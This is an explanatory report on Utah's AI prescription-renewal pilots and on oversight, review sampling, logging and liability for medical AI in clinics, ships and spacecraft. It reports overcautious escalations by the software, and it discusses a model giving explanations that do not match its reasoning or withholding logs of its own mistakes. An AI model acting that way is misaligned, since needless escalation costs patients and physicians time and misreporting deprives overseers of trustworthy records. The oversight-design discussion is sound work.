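A patient who wants to renew a prescription proves their identity and photographs the label or pill bottle. The software reads the drug and dose from the photograph, matches the name to the patient, and checks Surescripts, a national prescription network, for a more recent prescription. It then asks what the drug is for, whether it works and whether it causes side effects. It also asks about other medicines, allergies, new illnesses, symptoms and overdue laboratory tests. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it recommends a renewal for 30,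 60 or 90 days. The pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI system.

The software may renew only drugs on an approved list, which excludes controlled substances, and only a limited number of times before the patient has to see a clinician. It may not start a new drug or change a dose. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the list has 191 drugs and that the company left out all injectables.

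Under Part 3B of the agreement's Schedule B, a case can reach a physician in three ways. The patient can ask for a physician at any time, and a pharmacist with a concern can send the case to one. The software must also escalate the case automatically when it is too complex, the information conflicts, or the patient may have a complication from the drug. For example, if Surescripts shows a different dose, a physician decides.

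### From full review to sampling

Part 3C sets out how physicians' checks become lighter.

| Phase | What physicians review | When | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Every renewal decision | Before the prescription goes to the pharmacy | First 250 patients |
| Two | Every renewal decision | Afterwards | Next 1,000 patients |
| Three | 5–10% of renewals | Monthly, with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases and a yearly review of the whole system | Ongoing |

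The agreement lists what the company must measure in each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the software, but part 3C sets no minimum acceptable results. The company could therefore reach 250 patients without anyone having said beforehand what result would be too poor to continue.

The state has since tightened the first threshold. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that each group of drugs now moves to phase two separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and only with the office's approval. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* already described roughly this rule in January 2026, when the signed agreement still counted 250 patients overall.

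The change matters because 250 patients spread over 191 drugs is just over one patient per drug, so a mistake with a rarely used drug could easily have gone unnoticed. The office has also removed two drugs from the list: butalbital, a potentially habit-forming sedative in some headache tablets, and flecainide, a heart drug that can itself cause dangerous rhythms.

The pilot appears to still be in phase one, in which a physician must approve each renewal, so in practice Doctronic's software has worked as decision support so far. Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was in phase one seven months after it began, and the state has not announced a move to phase two. The pilot's first year ends in October 2026, and the office would have to approve any extension.

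### What five months of review found

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports results from the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The software escalated the remaining 28% of cases, and physicians considered 31% of those escalations overcautious.

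| Software's decision | Physician's view | Requests per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 655 |
| Renew | Wanted more information | 65 |
| Escalate | Agreed | 193 |
| Escalate | Overcautious | 87 |

The 65 requests in the second row matter most for the next phases, because those prescriptions would then go to the pharmacy before any physician had asked for the missing information. The 87 overcautious escalations took some of the patients' time and made some work for the physicians. The state's office called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system.

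A second physician reviewed the cases in which the first had wanted more information, and often disagreed with the first. Counting a renewal as appropriate if either physician approved it raises agreement from 91% to 97%, Fierce Healthcare reports. This calculation can only raise the figure, because no second physician reviewed the renewals that the first had approved, and some of those might also have looked doubtful. A fairer test would have two physicians review a random sample of all cases without seeing each other's answers.

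In slides for the medical board, the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* reports that physicians agreed with the software about as often as with each other. Agreement between physicians is a sensible standard for decisions on which competent doctors differ. But the reviewers worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal from the information the software had gathered, so they could miss anything it hadn't asked about. The state has started an independent evaluation.

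Access to patients' medical records could also reveal these gaps. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examines whether the pilot should require such access, and the slides list better access among the improvements to the pilot.

When Doctronic renews a prescription, it updates the patient's history in Surescripts but does not alert the doctor who first prescribed the drug, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). It leaves that to the patient, so the doctor may never learn of the renewal. This removes an easy form of review, because the original prescriber is probably the person most likely to notice that a renewal makes no sense.

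### The red-team report and the medical board

About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents. The company rated the AI's disagreements with physicians as posing no risk to moderate risk. An outside red team, which tested the system by attacking it, found possible vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse. The office replied that the pilot's safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely and that fixed blocks prevent the release of controlled substances.

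That reply is reasonable for typical users, but red teams worry about people who deliberately misuse the system, and random sampling is poor at finding them. If one patient in a thousand lies to obtain a drug, a reviewer who checks 100 cases a month has about a 10% chance of seeing such a case in a given month, and the false answers may look normal.

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter calling for the pilot's immediate suspension. They argued that every renewal requires a clinical reassessment, and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. They also objected that the state had not consulted them before signing the agreement.

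Officials refused the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). They pointed out that a physician was still reviewing every renewal, that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and that the state could cancel the pilot at any time. They also invited the board to examine the data, and the two sides have since formed a working group.

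The state's main argument justifies continuing phase one but not moving to phase three, in which physicians would see at most 10% of renewals. The American College of Physicians therefore asks the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals until there is independently validated evidence that they are safe and effective. Phase one can supply part of that evidence, which is a reason not to stop it now.

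In phase three, if the software still escalated 280 of every 1,000 requests and physicians checked 5–10% of the 720 it renewed, they would handle 316 to 352 cases. Most of these would be escalations, so cutting the number of overcautious ones would save more time than checking a smaller sample of renewals.

### Nolla's stricter schedule

*Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, October 2026) reported three further pilots, one of which lets software write first prescriptions for acne. The company, Nolla Health, may treat only adults with milder acne, using only medicines applied to the skin. Its software must refuse or escalate some patients, including anyone who is pregnant or breastfeeding.

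Nolla's schedule has physicians review prescriptions for the first 100 patients before release and for the next 400 in weekly batches after release. Physicians then check at least 10% of cases each month. In the first stage, two physicians must independently approve each prescription, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. To move to the next stage, the software's decisions must match the physicians' in at least 95% of cases, and it must never have missed a fixed exclusion.

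These pass marks are an improvement on Doctronic's original terms, but 100 patients are too few to show reliably whether the software meets them. If physicians agree in 95 of 100 cases, the true rate could still be as low as about 89%. The exclusion test is even weaker, because only patients who should be excluded can reveal a miss. If the first 100 include ten such patients and the software catches all ten, it could still miss about a quarter of them in the long run. Nolla could test this more quickly with a few hundred invented patients who each have one reason for exclusion.

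### What a clean record proves

The same difficulty applies to harmful errors. If reviewers find none in n cases, the highest error rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is close to 3/n when n is large.

| Cases without a harmful error | Stage of the Utah pilots | Error rate could still be |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Nolla, before release | 3.0% |
| 250 | Doctronic, phase one | 1.2% |
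| 500 | Nolla, after the weekly reviews | 0.6% |
| 1,250 | Doctronic, phases one and two | 0.24% |

After a perfect phase one, about 12 of the decisions for the next 1,000 patients could still be harmful. This is a good reason to review every decision in phase two, even though the prescriptions have already gone out.

The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every harmful error they see. If they recognise only 70%, finding none in 250 cases is consistent with a harmful error rate of up to about 1.7%. A health service can measure the share that reviewers recognise by secretly adding cases with known errors to their queue and counting how many they catch. It should repeat this test regularly, since people who have approved hundreds of correct decisions in a row tend to read the next one less carefully.

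The acceptable error rate also depends on the drug. Doctronic's list includes antihistamines for hay fever, but also apixaban and rivaroxaban, which prevent blood clots and can cause serious bleeding. An error rate of 1.2% might be tolerable for antihistamines but would be alarming for blood thinners, so each group of drugs should have its own error count and limit.

### How harm builds up between reviews

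Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions a month and each has a 0.5% chance of being harmful, so it makes about five harmful decisions in a typical month. The chance that a random sample of n decisions contains at least one of them is about 1 − 0.995^n. For a sample of 100 this is about 39%, so in most months the reviewers would find none.

| Decisions reviewed each month | Chance of seeing a harmful one | Average months until the first is found | Harmful decisions by then |
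|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 22% | 4.5 | 23 |
| 100 | 39% | 2.5 | 13 |
| 250 | 71% | 1.4 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 99% | 1.0 | 5 |

Choosing cases by risk makes the same number of reviews more likely to catch a harmful decision. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 decisions involve a risky drug, conflicting data or low confidence, and three of the five harmful decisions are usually among them. Reviewing 80 of those and 20 of the others raises the chance of seeing a harmful decision from 39% to about 92%. Reviewers still need the 20 ordinary cases because the software may be confidently wrong without any warning sign.

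The length of a treatment determines how much harm a late review can prevent. If a patient takes the wrong tablets every day for 90 days, a weekly review of all decisions catches the mistake after three or four days on average, and a monthly review catches it after about 15. A monthly review of a 10% sample misses nine out of ten mistakes. Unless someone else notices, the average patient with a wrong prescription takes it for about 82 days (0.1 × 15 + 0.9 × 90). Five such prescriptions a month lead to more than 400 days of wrong treatment, compared with about 18 if someone reviews everything weekly.

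For treatments that act within hours, such as insulin, a weekly review can protect only later patients. Planners should therefore base the review interval on how soon a wrong treatment could cause harm, which may be much sooner than the disease itself would. A week is soon enough to catch a wrong acne cream but may be too late for a wrong dose of a blood thinner.

### Why a small crew never has enough cases

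A surgeon responsible for four astronauts can read every decision instead of sampling, but that does not show how often the software makes mistakes. If it makes one treatment decision a week, a 26-month mission produces about 113. Even if none causes harm, the true rate of harm could still be 2.6%, and most of the decisions will have been about minor complaints. Collecting Doctronic's 250 cases at that pace would take almost five years.

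The cases are also less varied than you would expect from their number, because the same four people appear repeatedly. If a system handles one astronaut's back pain correctly ten times, reviewers still don't know whether it can recognise sepsis.

The evidence has to come from other settings. Fifty ships that each record one decision a week would collect 250 cases in five weeks, provided they all run the same software version. Rural clinics could also pool their cases in a shared register. Neither setting can reproduce the effects of weightlessness, so NASA would still need simulated patients and analogue missions.

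Reviews during the mission are still important because they let the surgeon correct the patient's treatment and notice changes, such as a sensor that has begun to read too high. Noticing a change takes fewer cases than measuring the rate of a rare error, because the surgeon can compare the software's readings and recommendations with earlier ones for the same person.

### What the log must contain

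Doctronic promises to log every decision point in its system. Such a log is useful only if a reviewer can reconstruct what information the software had, without relying on the software's own summary.

| Record | What the reviewer can find out |
|---|---|
| Original readings, images and conversation, with times | Whether the software left out or misread something |
| Missing tests and unanswered questions | Whether the decision was reasonable on what was known then |
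| Software version, thresholds and stock list in use | Whether engineers can reproduce the decision |
| All diagnoses considered, with probabilities | Whether it rated a dangerous alternative too low |
| Standing order used, and whether the link was working | Whether the system had authority to act |
| What the caregiver gave, changed or refused | Whether the fault was in the advice or in carrying it out |
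| The patient's condition at set times afterwards | Whether the treatment helped |
| Abstentions and decisions not to treat | Whether the patient missed a treatment they needed |

Developers often leave out the last two. Utah requires Doctronic to report both the renewals its software accepts and those it refuses, with random excerpts of each. Doctronic must also report any harm it becomes aware of, but a patient who becomes ill after a bad renewal may go to a hospital that has never heard of Doctronic, so the company may not learn of the harm. A clinic or ship can do better by checking every treated patient again at fixed times, such as one day and one week after treatment.

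The log should also include the software's stated reasons, but reviewers should treat them with caution because a language model can write a convincing explanation that does not match how it reached its answer. If engineers have the original inputs and the exact software version, they can change one input, such as the temperature, and see whether the decision changes. The log should accept new entries but never let the software alter old ones.

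A reviewer who knows that the patient died will tend to find the decision worse than it looked at the time. For at least some cases, the surgeon should therefore first see only the original data and write down what they would have done. They can then compare their answer with the software's decision and look at the outcome last.

Near Mars, the full log may be too large to send. The crew can send a short entry for every decision, and the surgeon can then choose which complete records to request. If the software chose which records to send, it would be least likely to send those containing mistakes it had not noticed.

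### When review should suspend the system's authority

In Utah's newer pilots, a company must report a severe adverse event, a critical system failure or a data breach within 24 hours, and physicians then resume reviewing every decision before release, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. An isolated site often has no physician who could do this. Suspending the software there leaves decisions to the caregiver and the paper protocol, so planners have to ask whether they would do better than the software.

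Some events should suspend authority after a single case, even if nobody comes to harm:

- the system exceeds a dose limit or treats a patient it should have excluded
- part of the log is missing or altered
- the software or a sensor changes without new tests
- a patient is seriously harmed and the treatment may be the cause.

Some disagreement between the surgeon and the software is normal, so suspension should depend on a numerical limit. If tests before departure showed that surgeons disagree with 5% of the software's decisions, two disagreements would be typical in 40 reviewed cases, and six or more would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. Six would therefore be a reasonable threshold for suspension. A crew may take months to reach 40 cases, so the surgeon should immediately examine all similar cases in the log after even one serious disagreement.

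A suspension should cover only the treatments that the problem affects. If the software has misread two skin photographs, the surgeon can withdraw its authority to treat rashes but still let it give antibiotics for sepsis. If the cause is a faulty clock or a corrupted drug table, the suspension has to cover every treatment that depends on it. In either case, the software can still give advice, which the caregiver may reject, and the caregiver needs a safe way to take over any treatment already running.

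An order from Earth to suspend the software's authority may arrive too late or, during a blackout, not at all. The separate recorder and the pump should therefore withdraw that authority automatically when the software breaks a fixed limit, and the crew's commander should be able to withdraw it at any time. The software should never be able to restore its own authority. Before the surgeon restores it, engineers should find the cause and run the corrected version on the logged cases, including those the old version got right, because a repair can introduce new mistakes.

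## Who is responsible when something goes wrong

Suspending a system protects the next patient, but the patient it has already harmed needs an explanation and perhaps money. "Who is responsible?" sounds like one question, but it contains at least four:

- Who had the authority to decide on the treatment?
- Who has to explain what happened?
- Who pays for the harm?
- Who gets the blame, from colleagues, a licensing board or a criminal court?

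Different people or organizations may authorize a treatment, explain what went wrong, take the blame and pay compensation. In many countries, an employer compensates an injured worker even if it did nothing wrong. A paramedic who correctly followed a standing order may have to explain a patient's death, although the physician who wrote the order authorized the treatment.

### One wrong injection

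In a hypothetical case, a storm damages a cargo ship's satellite antenna in mid-ocean. A sailor has a high fever and a painful cough. The ship's medical software identifies pneumonia as the likely cause and, under a standing order from a doctor on shore, recommends an injection of penicillin. The second officer, who has taken a short medical course, gives it. The sailor, who is allergic to penicillin, goes into shock and survives with brain damage.

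Investigators find five mistakes.

| Party | Mistake | What would have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The software displayed an empty allergy field as "Allergies: none" | Making the software ask whenever the field is empty |
| Shipping company | It lost the allergy records when it moved crew files to a new system | Comparing a sample of the new files with the old ones |
| Doctor who wrote the standing order | The order allowed penicillin if there was "no recorded allergy" | Requiring the officer to ask the patient |
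| Second officer | He read the screen and did not ask the sailor, who was awake | One short question |
| Ship's master | He sailed knowing that the backup satellite phone was broken | Repairing it in port |

The officer had authority to give the injection because the doctor had delegated that task in the standing order and the company had approved the software. The master could have forbidden the injection, since the international convention on safety at sea bars shipowners from stopping a master from making decisions to protect life, but the master had no medical reason to object.

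Only the developer knows why an empty field appeared as "none", only the company can trace the lost records, and only the officer can say what he saw and did. If one of them refuses to cooperate, the sailor's family may never learn what happened.

The shipping company would probably pay first, because the Maritime Labour Convention requires shipowners to pay for treating crew who fall ill or get hurt while serving. The company could then try to recover money from the developer.

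The officer would most likely get the blame, because he gave the injection and the log shows that he confirmed the allergy check. He did make a mistake, but it caused harm only because the software had presented missing information as a reassuring answer.

If the sailor had never shown any sign of an allergy, perhaps nobody would be at fault, but he would still need lifelong care. A system that pays only when someone is at fault would pay him nothing.

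### Can responsibility disappear?

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". People normally hold someone responsible only for what that person could foresee and control. If a machine's behaviour depends on what it has learned, its maker and user may both have been unable to foresee that behaviour. Robert Sparrow made a related argument about autonomous weapons in 2007, adding that the machine cannot be held responsible either, because guilt, shame and punishment make little sense when applied to it.

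*The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (Sparrow and Hatherley, 2019) rejects this conclusion for medical AI. Doctors constantly act under uncertainty. A doctor who prescribes a cancer drug doesn't know whether the tumour will respond. If the patient dies, colleagues judge whether the choice was reasonable given what the doctor knew. The same test works for a decision to rely on software. The paper holds the designer responsible for how the AI performs, the physician and the institution for choosing to use it, and the treating physician for acting on its output. If all of them met their obligations, the harm was an accident, like an allergic reaction nobody could have anticipated.

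This is compatible with Sparrow's earlier argument. He and Hatherley accept that there could be a responsibility gap if an AI had agency of its own, but they think no foreseeable medical system will have it.

Their reply applies well to the ship's case, since all five mistakes are ordinary human ones. But it relies on a treating physician to take responsibility for acting on the output, and the ship has no physician. That responsibility must then fall either on the officer, who cannot judge the diagnosis, or on the people who decided that the software could be used without a physician. Holding those people responsible seems fairer, because they had time to think and could have refused.

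Even if the philosophical gap does not exist, the source of a mistake can be hard to find in practice. An AI agent may take twenty steps, using models and databases from several companies, and the mistake may lie in any of them. The sources on true agents in the review by Li and colleagues suggest that such chains can make responsibility harder to allocate. A good log reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

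People may also pass responsibility to one another. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 20 developers, clinicians and researchers in the United States, describes an "accountability vacuum" in which developers call their systems mere tools, the organisations using them point to the developers' marketing, and clinicians remain liable. The paper recommends that companies disclose what a system can really do, as opposed to what its advertising promises.

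The study is small, and few of the people interviewed were practising clinicians. Several interviewees said that no clinical AI works without human oversight, but the American eye-screening system has been allowed to give results without a clinician since 2018. This confusion is some evidence for the researchers' point that people disagree about what these systems do.

Some legal scholars would make AI a legal person, as companies are. Zhang (2026), in *The legal dilemma of medical artificial intelligence in China*, rejects this for now, because AI has no will of its own and treating it as a person would confuse who is liable. An AI with legal personhood and an insurance fund could in principle compensate an injured patient, but it could not take the blame in any meaningful way, and its makers might use its legal status to avoid liability.

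### When the nearest person takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how blame for a failure in an automated system often falls on the nearest human, who had little control over it. She compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. When the person takes the blame, the reputation of the system and its makers is protected.

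One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel suggested it had closed, because the light showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. Early accounts put much of the blame on the operators. Another case is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot switched off. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand and made serious mistakes, but years of reliable automation had given them little practice in such conditions.

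When an automated system causes harm, one party may pay compensation while another is held criminally responsible. In 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking away from the road. Uber settled with the victim's relatives, and prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

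Clinicians fear being blamed when AI is involved in a patient's care. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues describe a "double bind" in American malpractice law, in which a physician may be liable for following harmful AI advice or for ignoring helpful advice. According to Zhang, the World Health Organization warned in its 2021 guidance that doctors could become "scapegoats" for technical decisions beyond their control if they alone are liable.

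The on-site caregiver is even more exposed to blame than a physician, because they have less training and often nobody to ask. But Elish's argument doesn't excuse everything a caregiver does. The second officer could have asked about allergies, as his course had taught him to. Caregivers should answer for the simple checks assigned to them, but not for the diagnosis. The employer should put this division in writing before departure, because after a death everyone involved has a reason to remember it differently.

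### The case for making the developer pay

When no clinician reviews the output, there is a strong case for holding the developer liable for errors. The American Medical Association has held since 2019 that developers of autonomous clinical AI are in the best position to manage liability for misdiagnosis and must accept it. Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company behind the eye-screening system, has argued the same. Clinics buy such software because their staff cannot read the photographs, so it would be odd to hold the staff responsible for a misreading.

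In most American states, the manufacturer of a drug or medical device can meet its duty to warn of dangers by warning the prescribing doctor, known as the learned intermediary, who then advises the patient. If there is no doctor, nobody passes on the warning, so the reason for excusing the manufacturer from warning the patient no longer applies.

The developer is also often the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, the American judge Learned Hand proposed that someone is negligent if they fail to take a precaution whose cost B is lower than the expected harm it would prevent:

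B < P × L,

where P is the probability of the harm and L is its size. Suppose that 1,000 ships use the software, that the empty allergy field injures one patient per 5,000 ships each year, and that each injury costs $1 million. The expected harm is 0.2 injuries, or $200,000, a year. If changing the software costs $50,000 once, the developer should do it. A company with ten ships faces only $2,000 of that harm a year, so it would have little financial reason to pay for the change itself. These numbers are invented, but the difference in scale is typical of software.

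There are good reasons not to make the developer pay for everything. The developer cannot stop a crew from attaching a sensor badly, and a shipping company that never had to pay would have less reason to keep accurate records. Developers might also refuse to sell to ships and remote clinics, where they cannot supervise use. A workable compromise is to make the developer liable for wrong outputs when staff used the system as instructed, and the deploying organisation liable for records, equipment, training and the decision to use the system in that setting. The patient should be able to claim the full amount from either, and the two can then divide the cost between them.

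Whoever is liable must be able to pay. A start-up may go bankrupt during a 26-month mission, so a space agency should require insurance that stays in force if the company fails.

### What Utah's agreement settles

Doctronic's software renews prescriptions in a Utah pilot, one of the few cases where the liability terms are public. The agreement is between the company, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the state's licensing division.

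| Term | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The company is "fully responsible" for monitoring, operating and maintaining its activities under the agreement | Doctronic must run the system properly | Whether it is at fault if a properly run system makes a wrong renewal |
| Harmed patients and third parties keep every legal remedy | Patients can sue the company | What they must prove, and whether a court would judge the software as a doctor or as a product |
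| The company must hold the two state agencies harmless | Doctronic bears claims and costs arising from its work | Whether it has enough money |
| The licensing division will not act against a clinician who is merely the named prescriber | Lending a name to a renewal does not endanger the clinician's licence | Whether a patient could sue that clinician |

The relief for the named prescriber covers only clinicians whom the company employs or contracts, and only if their sole reliance on the software is as the named prescriber and they don't interact directly with the patient or another health care provider. A physician who phones the pharmacist about a doubtful renewal would seem to lose it. The physicians who currently approve each renewal might lose it too, since they do more than serve as the named prescriber. These limits are presumably meant to keep clinicians accountable for real medical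 work, but they also give a named prescriber a reason not to get involved.

The relief also applies only to enforcement by the licensing division. It does not stop a patient from suing, because under another clause the agreement does not change the legal remedies of anyone harmed by the AI.

TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, finds the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability if a prescribing error injures a patient. She is right on the most important point, because the agreement only preserves any rights patients already have, and those are uncertain because courts have rarely had to decide whether software can commit malpractice. Mello also warns of "scope creep", in which a company makes significant changes to an accepted system with less scrutiny than it faced at first. Utah has some protection against this because Doctronic may renew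 only listed drugs and the office must approve changes to the plan in writing.

Alan Smith, who chairs Utah's medical licensing board but was speaking for himself, has also asked who is liable for a harmful refill. Reason's *Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment* (2026) quotes him and reports that the state is considering third-party auditors. Auditors could help explain a failure, but they would not determine who pays for it.

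Insurance may matter more to an injured patient than any of these clauses. The agreement requires the company to have adequate financial resources but doesn't mention insurance. Doctronic has bought malpractice insurance that holds the software to the same standard as a physician, according to Becker's Hospital Review. That is encouraging, although the policy doesn't bind a court to that standard. The company charged $4 per renewal in January, so a $1 million award would equal its income from 250,000 renewals.

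The agreement does less to ensure that patients get an explanation. Doctronic must log every decision, but its software is exempt from a state rule requiring telehealth providers to give patients access to their medical records. Patients may have rights to their data under federal law, but a company that takes over a doctor's task should have to give the patient the same record a doctor would.

### American rules on urgent decisions

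Utah can waive only its own rules, and the agreement leaves Doctronic subject to federal law. The FDA regulates medical devices, including some software. In 2016 Congress exempted some decision-support software from device regulation if it meets several conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must advise a health professional and let them independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

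The FDA's guidance on decision support, revised in January 2026, treats software for time-critical decisions as a device, because a professional in a hurry is unlikely to check its reasoning. A system for isolated emergencies could also fail to qualify for the exemption from device regulation if it reads ultrasound scans or if its user is a ship's officer rather than a health professional.

If software counts as a medical device, its maker must usually obtain the FDA's authorisation before selling it. It is less clear how this applies to software that NASA builds for its own crews and never sells. Authorisation doesn't determine who pays if a patient is harmed.

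The FDA has not taken a formal position on Utah. In January it declined to comment and said the matter was outside its purview, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that by July the agency had signalled that it did not plan to intervene. Lowell Schiller, a former chief counsel of the FDA, told Politico that the agency might leave the matter to the state or might later require the technology to comply with federal rules. A company planning a remote clinic therefore can't take the FDA's inaction as permission.

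### European rules

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 imposes its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include software for emergency patient triage and systems that rank emergency calls or dispatch ambulances. Most diagnostic software also counts as high-risk, because it is a medical device that needs certification by an outside body.

Makers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, override an output and stop the system. Organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. From the same date, organisations that use a listed triage system to make or help make decisions about patients must tell those patients that it is being used.

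The Act requires oversight that suits the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. It does not require a doctor to approve every output, so a stop switch and a trained caregiver might be enough on a ship. It is unclear whether a caregiver who cannot judge the diagnosis provides "effective" oversight, and a regulator may not settle this until after an accident.

These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as triage, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

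The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly counts software as a product. To claim compensation, an injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered harm and that the defect caused it, but not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, so a single wrong diagnosis does not prove a defect.

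Several provisions would help the sailor if EU law applied to him. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the developer refuses. If the software is so complex that proof is excessively difficult, the court can accept a likely defect or a likely causal link. The developer could not reduce its payment by blaming the officer's mistake, although it might recover part of the money from others afterwards. The law also covers commercial products that include a free open-source model, so a product's maker cannot avoid compensating the patient by blaming the model's creators.

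The directive does not cover clinicians' negligence. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal in 2025 that would have made fault-based claims over AI easier, so claims against the doctor who wrote the standing order still depend on national law.

### At sea, in combat and in space

The first uncertainty at sea is whose law applies. The ship may fly Panama's flag, the sailor may be Filipino, the doctor Danish and the developer American. The law of the flag state usually governs life on board, but the sailor might sue the developer in the United States. The Maritime Labour Convention has no rule on whether software on board can replace a shore doctor's advice when the link fails. American courts have long allowed seafarers to sue their employers for a ship doctor's negligence, but they do not seem to have decided whether the same applies to a program.

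A soldier harmed by medical care in combat often cannot sue anyone. The EU's AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes. In the United States, a 1950 Supreme Court decision bars service members from suing the government for injuries connected with their service. Congress has since allowed malpractice claims for care in military hospitals, but not in the field. American courts also protect contractors from liability if they built equipment to the government's precise specifications and disclosed the dangers they knew about. A wounded soldier may therefore receive disability benefits without anyone having to explain the error. An armed force that gives medics AI agents should set up its own independent inquiry, because a lawsuit will rarely force one.

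The main space treaties deal with states and barely address patients. Under the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, a country keeps jurisdiction over the spacecraft it has registered and the people on board. The 1972 Liability Convention makes countries pay for damage their space objects cause, but it excludes their own nationals and foreigners taking part in the flight, so it would not help an injured crew member. The partners in the International Space Station have agreed not to sue one another for most damage, but that agreement does not cover an astronaut's own injury claim. A civilian NASA astronaut would probably receive federal workers' compensation, which pays regardless of fault but generally prevents a lawsuit against the government. A private astronaut's compensation would depend heavily on the contract.

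Authority over treatment is also unsettled on a long mission. A commander with no medical training may want to overrule both the medical officer and the software, for instance to save the last course of an antibiotic. The agency should decide before launch whether to allow this, and if it does, it should require the commander to record the reason.

### What the patient agreed to

Most legal systems let clinicians treat an unconscious patient without consent if the treatment cannot wait and they know of no refusal, but the details vary. Zhang explains that Chinese law requires that there is an emergency, that nobody can obtain the opinion of the patient or close relatives, and that the head of the medical institution or an authorised person approves. A clinic that has lost contact with its institution could meet the approval requirement only if the institution had already authorised someone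 on site.

The emergency exception to consent depends on the patient's condition, not on the doctor's absence. The sailor with pneumonia was awake, so the officer needed his consent even though no doctor could answer. Asking for it might also have revealed the allergy.

Before launch, astronauts can consent to treatments the software may start if they cannot speak, and agree who may see their medical data. This is better than guessing their wishes in an emergency, but the consent may not be entirely free, because an astronaut who objects may fear losing a place on the crew. Nobody can foresee every situation a year and a half ahead, or know how the software will have changed by then. Planners should therefore keep the consent specific, ask again during the flight and after major updates, and let crew members withdraw it. Astronauts who agree to treatment should also keep their right to compensation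 if someone is careless.

Patients in ordinary clinics may not know that AI is used in their care, so they may have no chance to consent to it. Brown and Yamoah argue that people screened for tuberculosis in Tanzania are not told that software has read their X-ray or how often the software is wrong, and have no formal way to ask for a human reading. They write that studies in Zambia tested the accuracy of eye and chest screening but mostly did not address what patients knew. In Ghana, people describe symptoms to chatbots on their phones and may rely mainly on the answer to decide whether to see a doctor.

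Brown and Yamoah's paper is conceptual. They did not survey patients, and they acknowledge that nobody has systematically studied what patients in the region understand about such systems. Their claim that patients are uninformed therefore rests largely on the absence of any rule requiring disclosure or any record of it. Some health workers may well explain the software without recording that they did. A rule would still be justified, because a patient's knowledge should not depend on which health worker is on duty.

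Three minimum standards have been proposed. Patients should be told, in plain words and in their own language, that a computer has analysed their data. They or a clinician should be able to have a human professional review the output before anyone acts on it. Patients should also get an explanation they can understand. A health worker can give this information aloud, which works better than a long form for someone who cannot read.

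Utah already requires Doctronic to tell patients, before they discuss a prescription renewal with its software, that they are dealing with AI, how it will use their data and where they can complain. Patients must acknowledge the notice, and they can ask for a physician at any point.

The right to human review is the hardest to keep when there is no contact. If a patient has a collapsed lung and the pressure is rising, waiting for a professional to check the output could kill them. The caregiver can still explain the choice: "A computer program recommends this treatment. We cannot reach a doctor until tomorrow, and waiting that long is dangerous. Do you want it?" If the patient cannot answer, the caregiver should tell them afterwards that software chose the treatment, and a clinician should review the case with them once contact returns.
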